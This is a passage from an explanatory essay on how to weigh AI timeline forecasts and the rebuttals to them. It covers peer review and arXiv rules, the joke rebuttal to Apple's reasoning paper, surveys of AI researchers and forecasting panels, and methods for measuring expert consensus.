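That reply can be worth very little. In 2022, the ICML conference gave one of its top awards to a paper about training AI models without exposing private data. Other researchers showed that a proof in it assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove. In 2024, Nature published a paper suggesting that AI models would rapidly get worse if they trained on text written by earlier models. If true, this would be a reason to expect slower progress towards AGI. Critics replied that the experiments had trained each new model only on the output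 of the last one, whereas companies would keep using the rest of the internet. When the critics kept the real data, the models deteriorated little or not at all. Some of those critics helped to write the proposal for a refutations track, so they have an interest in the dispute, but it still shows that a peer-reviewed paper can depend on an assumption that a sceptical reader would reject.

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to review critiques as seriously as new research and to involve the criticized authors in the process. Their proposal appeared in the first NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for an opinion. NeurIPS (2025) reports that the track accepted 40 of 496 papers, rejected some with high scores, and missed its deadlines because too many reviewers failed to submit their reviews.

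For 2026, NeurIPS has added a narrower track. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites studies that test claims published in leading machine learning conferences and journals since 2025, and a partner journal has to accept each study first. titotal could not have used this track, because AI 2027 appeared on a website, and neither could a critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The track that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed is also meant for rebuttals of conference papers, so most rebuttals of timeline forecasts would not qualify even if every conference adopted it.

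arXiv has meanwhile become harder to use for this purpose. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would take position papers and reviews of the literature only after a journal or conference had accepted them. 404 Media reports that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references, because language models had made them so easy to write. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. It still takes ordinary research papers without prior review, as The Decoder notes. A critic who re-runs a forecaster's model can therefore still post the result, but one who argues that the premises are implausible may have to find a conference first, or use a blog. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, also risk a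 year's suspension.

These rules make a paper on arXiv a little less likely to be worthless. They also mean that a rebuttal isn't necessarily weak just because it isn't on arXiv.

Another approach is to pay for reviews and publish them. The Unjournal, a non-profit organisation, commissions experts to evaluate papers that are already public, mostly in economics and social science. It posts their reports and numerical ratings, along with any reply from the authors, but doesn't publish the papers themselves. Readers can then see what the referees objected to, which they can't learn from an ordinary acceptance. This would suit timeline forecasts well, since a forecast can be reviewed wherever it appeared and nobody has to wait to read it. The AI Futures Project did something similar on a small scale when it paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each for their criticism, but in that case the forecasters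 chose which criticism to reward.

### The joke that refuted Apple

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a preprint about AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Sceptics took this as evidence that language models alone would not lead to AGI.

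Within days a reply was circulating under the title *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. It had the equations and references of a normal scientific paper and listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that AI enthusiasts were passing it around as a refutation. But its human author, Alex Lawsen, had meant it as a joke. The Decoder reports that he called it full of errors and found its spread "kind of scary". A researcher then told him that conferences regularly receive papers of similar quality. Lawsen concluded, in a post quoted in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025), that his satire was "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit".

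One of the errors was in the reply's main argument, which attributed the models' failures to limits on how much text they could produce. A puzzle with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the first version assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. On that assumption, a model with room for 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would run out at six or seven disks, roughly where the failures began. But the models wrote the list only once. The corrected version, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), calculates that at ten tokens a move they had room for 12 or 13 disks. Most of them failed before nine disks, which take only 511 moves and about 5,000 tokens. Length limits therefore could not explain the collapse, and the corrected version argues instead that the models chose to stop early.

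The joke also contained a good objection. Apple's researchers had used a second puzzle, about getting people across a river in a boat that holds three. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people, but the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. This objection is correct regardless of who made it or why. It was a mistake to trust the reply and share it as a refutation, but also to dismiss all of it after hearing it was a joke.

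### Checking a rebuttal that nobody has reviewed

How a rebuttal looks is now very weak evidence of the work behind it, because a language model can produce the equations and references in minutes. A reader without much expertise can still check several things about it.

If the rebuttal depends on a calculation, the critic should have published the code. The most useful check is whether the critic first reproduced the forecaster's result. A critic who gets a different date from the same assumptions may have misunderstood the model, and the rest of the criticism could then be about something the forecaster never said. Many objections need no code. For example, a calculator is enough to check when the AI 2027 curve reaches infinity.

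The amount of data behind a claim also matters. To show that the models understood the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen asked them to write a program that solves it with 15 disks, and reports "very high accuracy". He gives no figures, and admits in a footnote that he couldn't afford enough trials for a strong statistical test. The result may well be right, since the program is a standard exercise, but the reader has to take his word for it. A model that can write the program may also still make mistakes when carrying out thousands of moves itself.

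The forecaster's response is often the best evidence of whether a criticism is right. Forecasters have an incentive to defend their work, so when Lifland agreed that the code was wrong, readers who couldn't program had good grounds to believe it. A response can also expose the critic's mistakes, such as titotal's mistaken claim that the write-up left out dates, which were in one of its tables. Silence is much weaker evidence, because busy people ignore good and bad criticism alike. Both sides may also have edited their work since, so it is worth checking that an objection still applies to the current version.

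Finally, independent researchers may have repeated the work. Sharing a rebuttal widely adds no evidence if none of the people sharing it have checked it. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues re-ran two of Apple's puzzles. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give their moves in stages, so length limits did not fully explain the failures. After the team removed the impossible versions of the river puzzle, the models easily solved cases with more than 100 pairs of people.

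## Measuring what experts expect

Most people can't run a forecaster's model or check an objection to it, so they ask what experts think. The usual answer is a date from a survey, such as 2047, and sceptics cite such dates as evidence against forecasts of earlier dates. But the survey that produced the 2047 date also produced 2040, 2057 and 2116, depending on the wording of the question.

### Who answers

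Katja Grace and her co-authors invite people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take a survey. They ask about HLMI, which is defined in terms of tasks, all of which machines must be able to do, and about "full automation of labour", when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
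|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers at five conferences and in one journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 15% of them responded. That rate is normal for such a large survey, but it leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose the respondents gave HLMI by 2047 an average chance of 50%, and those who didn't respond would have said 40%. The average for the whole group would then be 41.5%, and nobody could detect the difference from the survey data alone.

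Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents got $50 for about 16 minutes' work. In an earlier test on a small part of the list, the payment had raised the response rate substantially.

The survey team also looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people in Asia 84% as likely. These gaps bias the overall forecast only if the underrepresented groups expect different dates. Expected dates did not differ significantly by citation count. Respondents who earned their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but correcting for Asia's lower response rate would move the overall date by only about a year.

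People from industry were also underrepresented, with a share among respondents that was 61% of their share among non-respondents. Working in industry didn't clearly affect the answers, but staff at the few companies that build the most advanced models may answer differently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought that AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's employees see new models before the public does, but they may also have joined because they already expected AI to become very powerful, so their confidence is only partly evidence of inside knowledge.

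Only 7.6% of Grace's respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. They are a more representative sample than the enthusiasts who volunteered for AI Digest's survey, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. But most of Grace's respondents were giving a date for something they had not studied closely, and nobody has shown that these experts on AI are good at forecasting it.

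### Seventeen years from one change of wording

Half of the respondents saw three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach each one. The other half saw three periods, 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the probability of HLMI within each. Someone with a settled view would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

The first group's combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, or by 2040. The second group's gave the same chance within 34 years, or by 2057. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of wording at ten to 15 years, which is too low for this question, where the gap was 17 years. The same effect had appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which put the 50% date at 2047.

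Grace and colleagues fitted a curve from a standard family, the gamma distributions, to each person's three answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually misses some of the three points slightly. It also always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that machines may never do everything. When respondents wrote "never", the team entered 100 million years.

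The fitted curves matter most for distant dates. One version of the question about occupations asked respondents about periods of up to 50 years, ending in 2073. The published date for full automation is 2116. For everyone who answered that version and gave less than a 50% chance by 2073, the formula extrapolates beyond their answers to find the date when their curve reaches 50%.

Dates that far away can also move quickly. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but that doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave similar answers to the rest. Over the same 14 months, the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel,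 moved earlier by an average of only one year. Respondents expected most of those tasks within a decade, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, it seems unlikely that many respondents had worked out their HLMI date task by task.

### Every task or every occupation

The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation is harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. But respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance only by 2037.

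The respondents need not have contradicted themselves, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the two questions to different people. About 1,700 people answered the question about tasks, and 774 answered the one about occupations. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between groups that large, and a gap of more than 60 years had appeared in both earlier surveys.

The earlier questions may have affected the dates respondents gave for all occupations. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be replaced. Somebody who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date than somebody who reads "every task" without a particular job in mind. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which look less safe from automation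 now than they did in 2023.

The HLMI question also included the assumption that no major disaster would interrupt science, and the other question didn't. But respondents would have to think a long interruption very likely for this difference to add 69 years.

Some respondents may have misread the question about occupations as asking about adoption. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labour" sounds like a world where machines have already taken the jobs. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment.

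Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Researchers' answers can be more stable on other subjects. Four different questions about AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad all gave medians of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The answers of people with less relevant training can vary much more with the wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between two ways of asking.

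If most of the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 comes from the wording of the questions, then neither date is what researchers really think. Newspapers and forecasters nearly always quote the earlier one. AI Impacts, Grace's research group, admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that its headline date was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation.

### One date from thousands of answers

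Even with the wording fixed, the answers can be combined in more than one way. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. Grace and colleagues use the mean, which takes account of how confident each person is, but one very confident person can change it a lot. The median is the middle researcher's answer, and it would still be 20% if the first researcher had said 30%.

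Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, giving tasks and occupations equal weight. In his analysis, the median expert thought full automation of either kind was 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The published result for tasks alone was a 50% chance by 2047. Both results come from the same survey, and neither contains an arithmetic error.

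Adamczewski's version also shows how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%, and a quarter put it higher. A single median doesn't show this spread, so a reader could easily take "experts expect HLMI in 2047" to mean that most of them named a date near 2047.

The survey is therefore weak evidence against short timelines. Its combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and HLMI is a more demanding milestone than the superhuman coder whose arrival Lifland and Jurkovic tried to forecast. This makes it hard to argue from the survey that AI 2027 is absurd for placing the easier milestone in the same year.

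### Newer surveys and standing panels

Grace's group ran the survey again in December 2024 but released the results only in 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the full title, researchers expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought", but at least one forecast moved later. In 2023 researchers expected a famous unsolved mathematics problem to be solved in about 2050, and Todd reports a median of about 2054 in the 2024 survey.

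Because of the delay, even the newest of these surveys describes opinion from before AI 2027 was published. More recent surveys of researchers have tended to ask about other things. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports one in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That doesn't show when they expect AGI, since a researcher might want to slow down because they expect AGI in two years or because of harm AI is already doing.

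A standing panel avoids some of these problems, because the same people answer repeatedly and researchers can score their short-term forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one such panel, LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members, who include computer scientists, economists and technologists, answer new questions every month. The Institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments.

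In 2022 the Institute had also held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival, with 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 people who study such risks in general. Their forecasts covered many topics, including advanced AI.

| Group | When | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Advanced AI | 2060 |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | Advanced AI | 2046 |
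| Published AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| LEAP's experts | 2026 | A majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |

The three expert dates measure different things, so their closeness could be a coincidence. LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that no majority would form before 2100, and their median of 2050 leaves those cases out. Counting them as late arrivals would have made the median later. On the other hand, LEAP's milestone requires a vote, while HLMI requires only that machines could do the work.

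Even when a question is carefully worded, its results can be misreported. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute announced that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. A reader pointed out that the experts had instead been asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best description of progress. If every expert were sure that 23% of the panel would choose it, the average answer would be 23%, even though no expert thought there was any chance that most of the panel would. The Institute later corrected its description.

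### The 76% who doubted scaling

Sceptics often cite a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey was part of a report on the state of the field, written between summer 2024 and spring 2025 by 24 experienced researchers whom the association's president chose.

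The question was about methods and did not mention a date. A researcher might give scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2035 and, if it doesn't, give a new idea a 40% chance of doing so by then. She would belong to the 76%, but her total probability of AGI by 2035 would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. A colleague who thinks scaling will work but take until 2070 would belong to the other 24%. If a new idea produced AGI in 2033, the 76% would have been right.

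Respondents may also have meant different things by "current approaches". Todd lists four sources of recent progress: larger training runs on text, reinforcement learning, letting models work for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. A researcher who took scaling to mean only larger training runs could doubt it and still expect much more progress from the other three.

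The result counts against a forecast that depends on scaling alone, because 76% of the respondents doubted one of its premises. It is weak evidence against AI 2027, because in that scenario AI speeds up research and finds better algorithms. To use the survey against that scenario, a critic would have to show that the respondents also doubted that AI could do this.

### Predictions before 2012

How much to trust an expert's date depends partly on how accurate experts have been before. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The most common prediction was that such AI was 15 to 25 years away at the time. They found no support for the old claim that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

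Sarma and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and failed predictions. The comparison with non-experts is invalid because the published data didn't record who was an expert, as Grace pointed out in 2016. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had mistaken a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction for one recording expertise.

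The data have other weaknesses. Armstrong and Sotala had to assign a single date to each prediction, even the vague ones. People with something striking to say are also more likely to publish, so the database may not represent what most researchers believed at the time. And a prediction isn't wrong just because similar ones failed. If someone said in 2012 that AI was 20 years away, that can't be shown false until 2032, even though the same prediction made in 1970 was wrong.

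Still, the 95 predictions differ so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. That conclusion doesn't depend on the misread column, and it is a good reason not to rely on any one expert's date.

### Eighteen months of fast progress

In his October 2026 comparison of forecasts with events, Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could include his own forecasts.

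| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
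| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd compares central estimates with results and doesn't apply a scoring rule, so his comparison can't show how much probability each group had given to results like these. He also chose which forecasts to include. But FrontierMath scores reached 94% more than three years before he had expected them to reach 97%, and most of the panel had expected even slower progress. These forecasts wouldn't score well under any reasonable scoring rule.

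It is less clear that the experts were more skilful than the superforecasters. After 18 months of fast progress, the forecasters who expected the fastest progress will look best, whether or not their reasoning was sound. If progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters might have been more accurate. The questions also depend on each other, since the same improvements in models raised scores on mathematics and programming and brought in revenue. Five misses in the same direction are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

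Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now. This matters for AGI because many definitions require AI to do most paid work. Superforecasters could be badly wrong about benchmarks and still be right that AI will take decades to do most jobs.

### A mathematics problem solved 28 years early

The 2054 forecast for mathematics turned out to be the least accurate. The 2023 survey had described the milestone as solving one problem from a list of long-standing ones, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

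Hardly anyone expected this. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict it in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

A median of 2054 doesn't rule out a solution in 2026, so how badly the researchers did depends on the probability they gave to an early one. The combined forecast for HLMI had a median 24 years away but still gave a 10% chance of HLMI within the first four years. If the curve for mathematics had a similar shape, the researchers in December 2024 gave something like a 5% chance of a solution by the end of 2026. That would be a serious miss, with a log score of about 3, and a rival who had said 50% would have given the outcome ten times the probability.

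Their other dates cannot all be 28 years too late. Subtracting 28 years from 2047, their date for HLMI, gives 2019, when machines could not do every task.

The order of the researchers' dates is more informative. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, reach HLMI in 2047, and solve a Millennium problem in mathematics in 2050. On that view, an AI that could solve a Millennium problem would probably be able to do nearly everything else as well. AI has now solved one of these problems but still can't wire a house, which is the reverse of the order the researchers expected.

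The researchers could have been wrong about the general pace of progress or about mathematics in particular. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can practise on millions of problems and find out at once whether it has succeeded. Electrical work doesn't provide such quick, automatic feedback. If the researchers underestimated AI only in mathematics, the solution has little bearing on when AI will do everything else.

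Suppose a reader gave HLMI by 2035 a 30% chance before hearing about the solution. If she thinks the news was four times as likely in a world where HLMI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't, she should move to 63%. If she thinks mathematics is a special case, and the news was only 1.3 times as likely, she should move to 36%. The results for programming and revenue suggest that the researchers' error goes beyond mathematics, though probably not to every field, since robots have progressed slowly.

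The errors have also gone in both directions. Researchers in the 2022 and 2023 surveys gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in all three. The later answers suggest that researchers in 2016 were too optimistic about most of these tasks, even though they expected HLMI later than the 2022 and 2023 researchers did.

Whether to correct an expert forecast for these misses also depends on when the experts made it. The December 2024 survey came before all of the results in Todd's comparison, so there is a good case for moving its dates earlier. LEAP's experts gave their 2050 date in 2026, when many of the surprises were already public. They may have taken those surprises into account, so moving their date earlier for the same reasons could count the evidence twice.

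## Deciding whether experts have accepted a refutation

Surveys of when experts expect AGI don't show what those experts think of a particular forecast or of the case against it, though critics who say that experts have rejected a timeline forecast usually cite such surveys. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may still think that titotal's critique of AI 2027 failed. Lifland accepted several of titotal's points and expects AGI soon, so a survey of dates would wrongly suggest that he rejected them.

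Grace's surveys and the AAAI's asked researchers about the future of AI, not about whether anyone had refuted a named forecast. Surveys that do ask this are hard to find. A useful one would name the forecast, its version and the criticism, and would let people answer that they hadn't read them. For AI 2027, it could ask people whether they agree with this statement:

> titotal's critique of June 2025 showed that the AI 2027 timelines model, as published that April, does not support the dates it produced.

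Without such a poll, a judge has to infer what experts think from other evidence, and her own impression is a poor guide. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* puts agreement in the scientific literature that humans are changing the climate at 97% to 99.9%, while the public's estimates of that agreement ranged from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland.

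### Counting papers

Climate researchers have measured agreement by counting papers. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes published an analysis of 928 abstracts on "global climate change" from the previous decade. She judged that 75% accepted, openly or by implication, that human activity was warming the planet. The rest took no position.

John Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing who had written it. They disagreed on a third of the abstracts at first and on about 16% after comparing their reasons. A third person settled the remaining disagreements.

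| Position on whether humans are causing global warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those taking a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses it | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | |

The economist Richard Tol objected to leaving out the last row. The Niskanen Center's *Should skeptics concede the climate consensus* notes that including it cuts the consensus from 97% to 33%. Cook and colleagues replied that scientists rarely restate what they all accept. By Tol's method, geologists would have no consensus that continents move, because hardly any current papers say so. Cook's team had also asked authors to rate their own full papers. Of the papers whose abstracts took no position, the authors rated 54% as endorsing the consensus.

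This defence doesn't work for AI timelines. A geologist who never mentions that continents move usually still assumes that they do, but a researcher who writes about image recognition relies on neither AI 2027 nor titotal's critique, so her silence isn't evidence for or against either. Most of the documents that take a side are blog posts, which a search of journals would miss. It would be more informative to count only work that would have to change if the critique were right, such as other forecasts that assume each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

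### Watching a dispute close

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman used citations to track scientific disputes without reading the papers. While scientists disagree, papers tend to cite others in the same camp, so a map of the citations splits into clusters. As a consensus forms, the division into clusters weakens.

The measure they used, modularity, is the share of citations that stay within a cluster minus the share that would do so by chance. Suppose a field has two equal camps. If researchers ignored the camps, half of their citations would stay within their own camp. If 90% do, modularity is 0.4. If that share later falls to 55%, modularity drops to 0.05 and the division has almost disappeared.

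Shwed and Bearman tested the method on questions scientists have since settled. For example, scientists now agree that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) distinguishes three patterns. Climate researchers settled questions quickly and moved on to new ones. Smoking researchers in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions. Research on autism and vaccines showed a flat pattern, because scientists were answering irrelevant criticism from outside the field.

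Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that Shwed and Bearman's method treats every citation as supportive, although researchers also cite papers to criticise them. Shwed and Bearman replied that separating supportive citations from critical ones would require expert judgement, which they had designed the method to avoid.

The objection that a citation may not signal agreement is hard to answer for AI timelines. titotal cited AI 2027 to criticize it, and Mowshowitz cited titotal largely to defend AI 2027. Software that counted every citation as agreement would put all three in one cluster and detect no dispute. There are also too few documents about any one forecast for the clusters to mean much.

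### A bar of 95%

In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, the philosopher Peter Vickers proposes two criteria for deciding whether scientists agree enough. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to state the claim without hedging, and their community must be large, international and diverse in perspective. He says that no claim meeting both has ever been overturned. For example, geologists agreed that continents move before anyone had instruments to detect the movement, and later measurements confirmed it.

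Physics around 1900 looks like a counterexample to Vickers's rule, since many physicists were sure of laws that relativity and quantum mechanics soon replaced. Vickers has replied that the community wasn't diverse, because about 99% of those physicists were men. That reply is weak, because he would have to show that the lack of women also meant a lack of different views about physics. If he can call a community too uniform after its consensus has collapsed, his rule is very hard to test.

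A prediction about AGI could hardly meet the 95% criterion before its date. In 2026 a careful expert can't say without hedging that AGI won't arrive by 2032, even if she thinks it very unlikely. But she can say flatly that a forecaster's code contains an error, so experts can firmly agree that an argument has failed long before they could agree that the predicted date is wrong.

Polls of scientists can show less than 95% agreement even on settled questions. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, by Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, reports a poll emailed in June 2023 to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. The poll contained one statement, that science had established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. A third of the scientists replied, and 93.2% of those agreed. Lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain the shortfall,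 because physicists agreed about as often as everyone else.

Some of the disagreement was probably about the wording. At CONICET, Argentina's national research council, only 78% agreed with the original statement. The team later asked scientists there about a simpler statement, that scientific evidence shows COVID-19 is caused by a virus, and 142 of 143 agreed.

Vickers and colleagues concluded that comparing polls is better than applying a fixed threshold. If 93% of respondents agree that a virus causes COVID-19, then 93% agreement on another question in the same format is a solid consensus. A poll about AI 2027 could set its own baseline by asking whether the model's code contained an error, which its authors admit it did. If 90% agreed that it did and 86% agreed that the model didn't support its dates, the second result would be close to full agreement.

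The network now includes 80 institutions and about 50,000 scientists, but it would need new members before it could poll experts on AI. The 2023 poll covered only the natural and health sciences and left out everyone in industry, where much of the work on advanced AI happens.

A poll like Vickers's would have the advantage of speed. When he polled astrobiologists in February 2024, agreement with his statement was 88.8% after three days and 86.5% when the poll closed after two weeks. Grace's group took more than a year to release the results of its December 2024 survey, and by then many respondents could have changed their minds.

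A percentage is more informative than a list of names. Vickers and colleagues calculate that if the world has ten million scientists, broadly defined, 1,000 of them could sign a petition that the other 99.99% disagree with. An open letter against a timeline forecast would show that some experts reject the forecast, but not what share of them do.

### When agreement is evidence

Holden Thorp, the editor of the journal Science, complains that the public mistakes scientific consensus for the result of an opinion poll. In *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, Hawks reports Thorp's concern that opponents can then discredit a consensus just by finding some scientists who disagree. Thorp thinks what matters is how the scientists came to agree.

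In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that we can infer that experts know something if knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement. They might instead have been lucky, shared a bias, or agreed in public because it suited them. Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when experts share standards, have several lines of evidence that support the same conclusion, and are socially diverse. These conditions are matters of degree, and expert opinion on AI timelines meets all three only weakly.

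Shared standards ensure that people are agreeing about the same thing. Miller cites a 1994 UN conference on population as a failure, because delegates from many countries endorsed a document that left terms such as "women's empowerment" open to interpretation. Two experts who say that "AGI is not close" may likewise agree only on the wording if one means the Automated Coder and the other means machines that can do every job. Experts may also disagree about what counts as evidence. Cowen wants formal models and peer review, while Lifland is willing to adjust a rough model by judgement.

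Experts can reach a consensus without fully agreeing about concepts. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same equations, and Miller thinks they can have a knowledge-based consensus about the equations' predictions. Similarly, titotal and Lifland could agree about what the AI 2027 code did while disagreeing about almost everything else.

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they have checked the argument independently. Suppose an expert is right 70% of the time about whether an argument is sound. If she rejects a forecast's argument, her rejection multiplies the odds that it is unsound by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If ten such experts each check the argument separately and all reject it, the factor is about 4,800. If nine of them trust the tenth without checking, it is still about 2.3. Most real cases fall between these two, since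 people who read a critique and think it through are partly independent of its author. Miller adds that a group whose members divide up the work and argue with each other can be more reliable than isolated individuals.

Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and argue that the signal is stronger because all three have moved towards earlier dates. They overstate the independence, because surveyed researchers, Metaculus users and modellers all see the same AI releases, and many of them read the same METR graph. If time horizons exaggerate what AI can do, many forecasts of early dates could be wrong for the same reason. Critics' objections aren't independent either if they all rely on titotal.

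When experts are socially diverse, their agreement is less likely to come from a shared interest or bias. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, many scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia dismissed the idea that continents move, while scientists in South Africa were more open to it, so a poll of American scientists alone would have been misleading.

Interests divide AI experts too. Companies can raise money more easily if investors expect AGI soon, and researchers who work on its dangers may find more funding. An academic who has said for years that AGI is far away has a reputation to protect. Experts' agreement is most convincing when it goes against their interests, as when AI company staff accept a criticism of a forecast that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field draws on few disciplines, and suggest bringing in historians of technology, cognitive scientists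 and econometricians.

Even a diverse group can agree for bad reasons. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that scientists with different biases have often ended up supporting the same theory. For example, academics might reject a forecast because it appeared on a blog, economists because growth has always been slow, and company staff because they fear regulation, without any of them having examined the argument.

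### What official panels say

No international panel settles whether experts have accepted a refutation of an AI timeline forecast, in the way that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change settles many questions about the climate. The closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 countries support. It gives no agreed date for AGI. The January 2025 edition described experts as divided over whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. It also distinguished AGI, which it described as having no universal definition, from the "general-purpose AI" that already existed and was its main subject.

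The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel must summarize existing research every year, but it doesn't have to name a date for AGI or judge individual forecasts.

If either body named a date, a judge would still have to ask whether its members believed it. Miller describes a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and thought that the public couldn't cope with uncertainty. A panel that reports a disagreement is easier to believe, because it gives up the influence it would gain by appearing unanimous.

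### How the verdict depends on who counts

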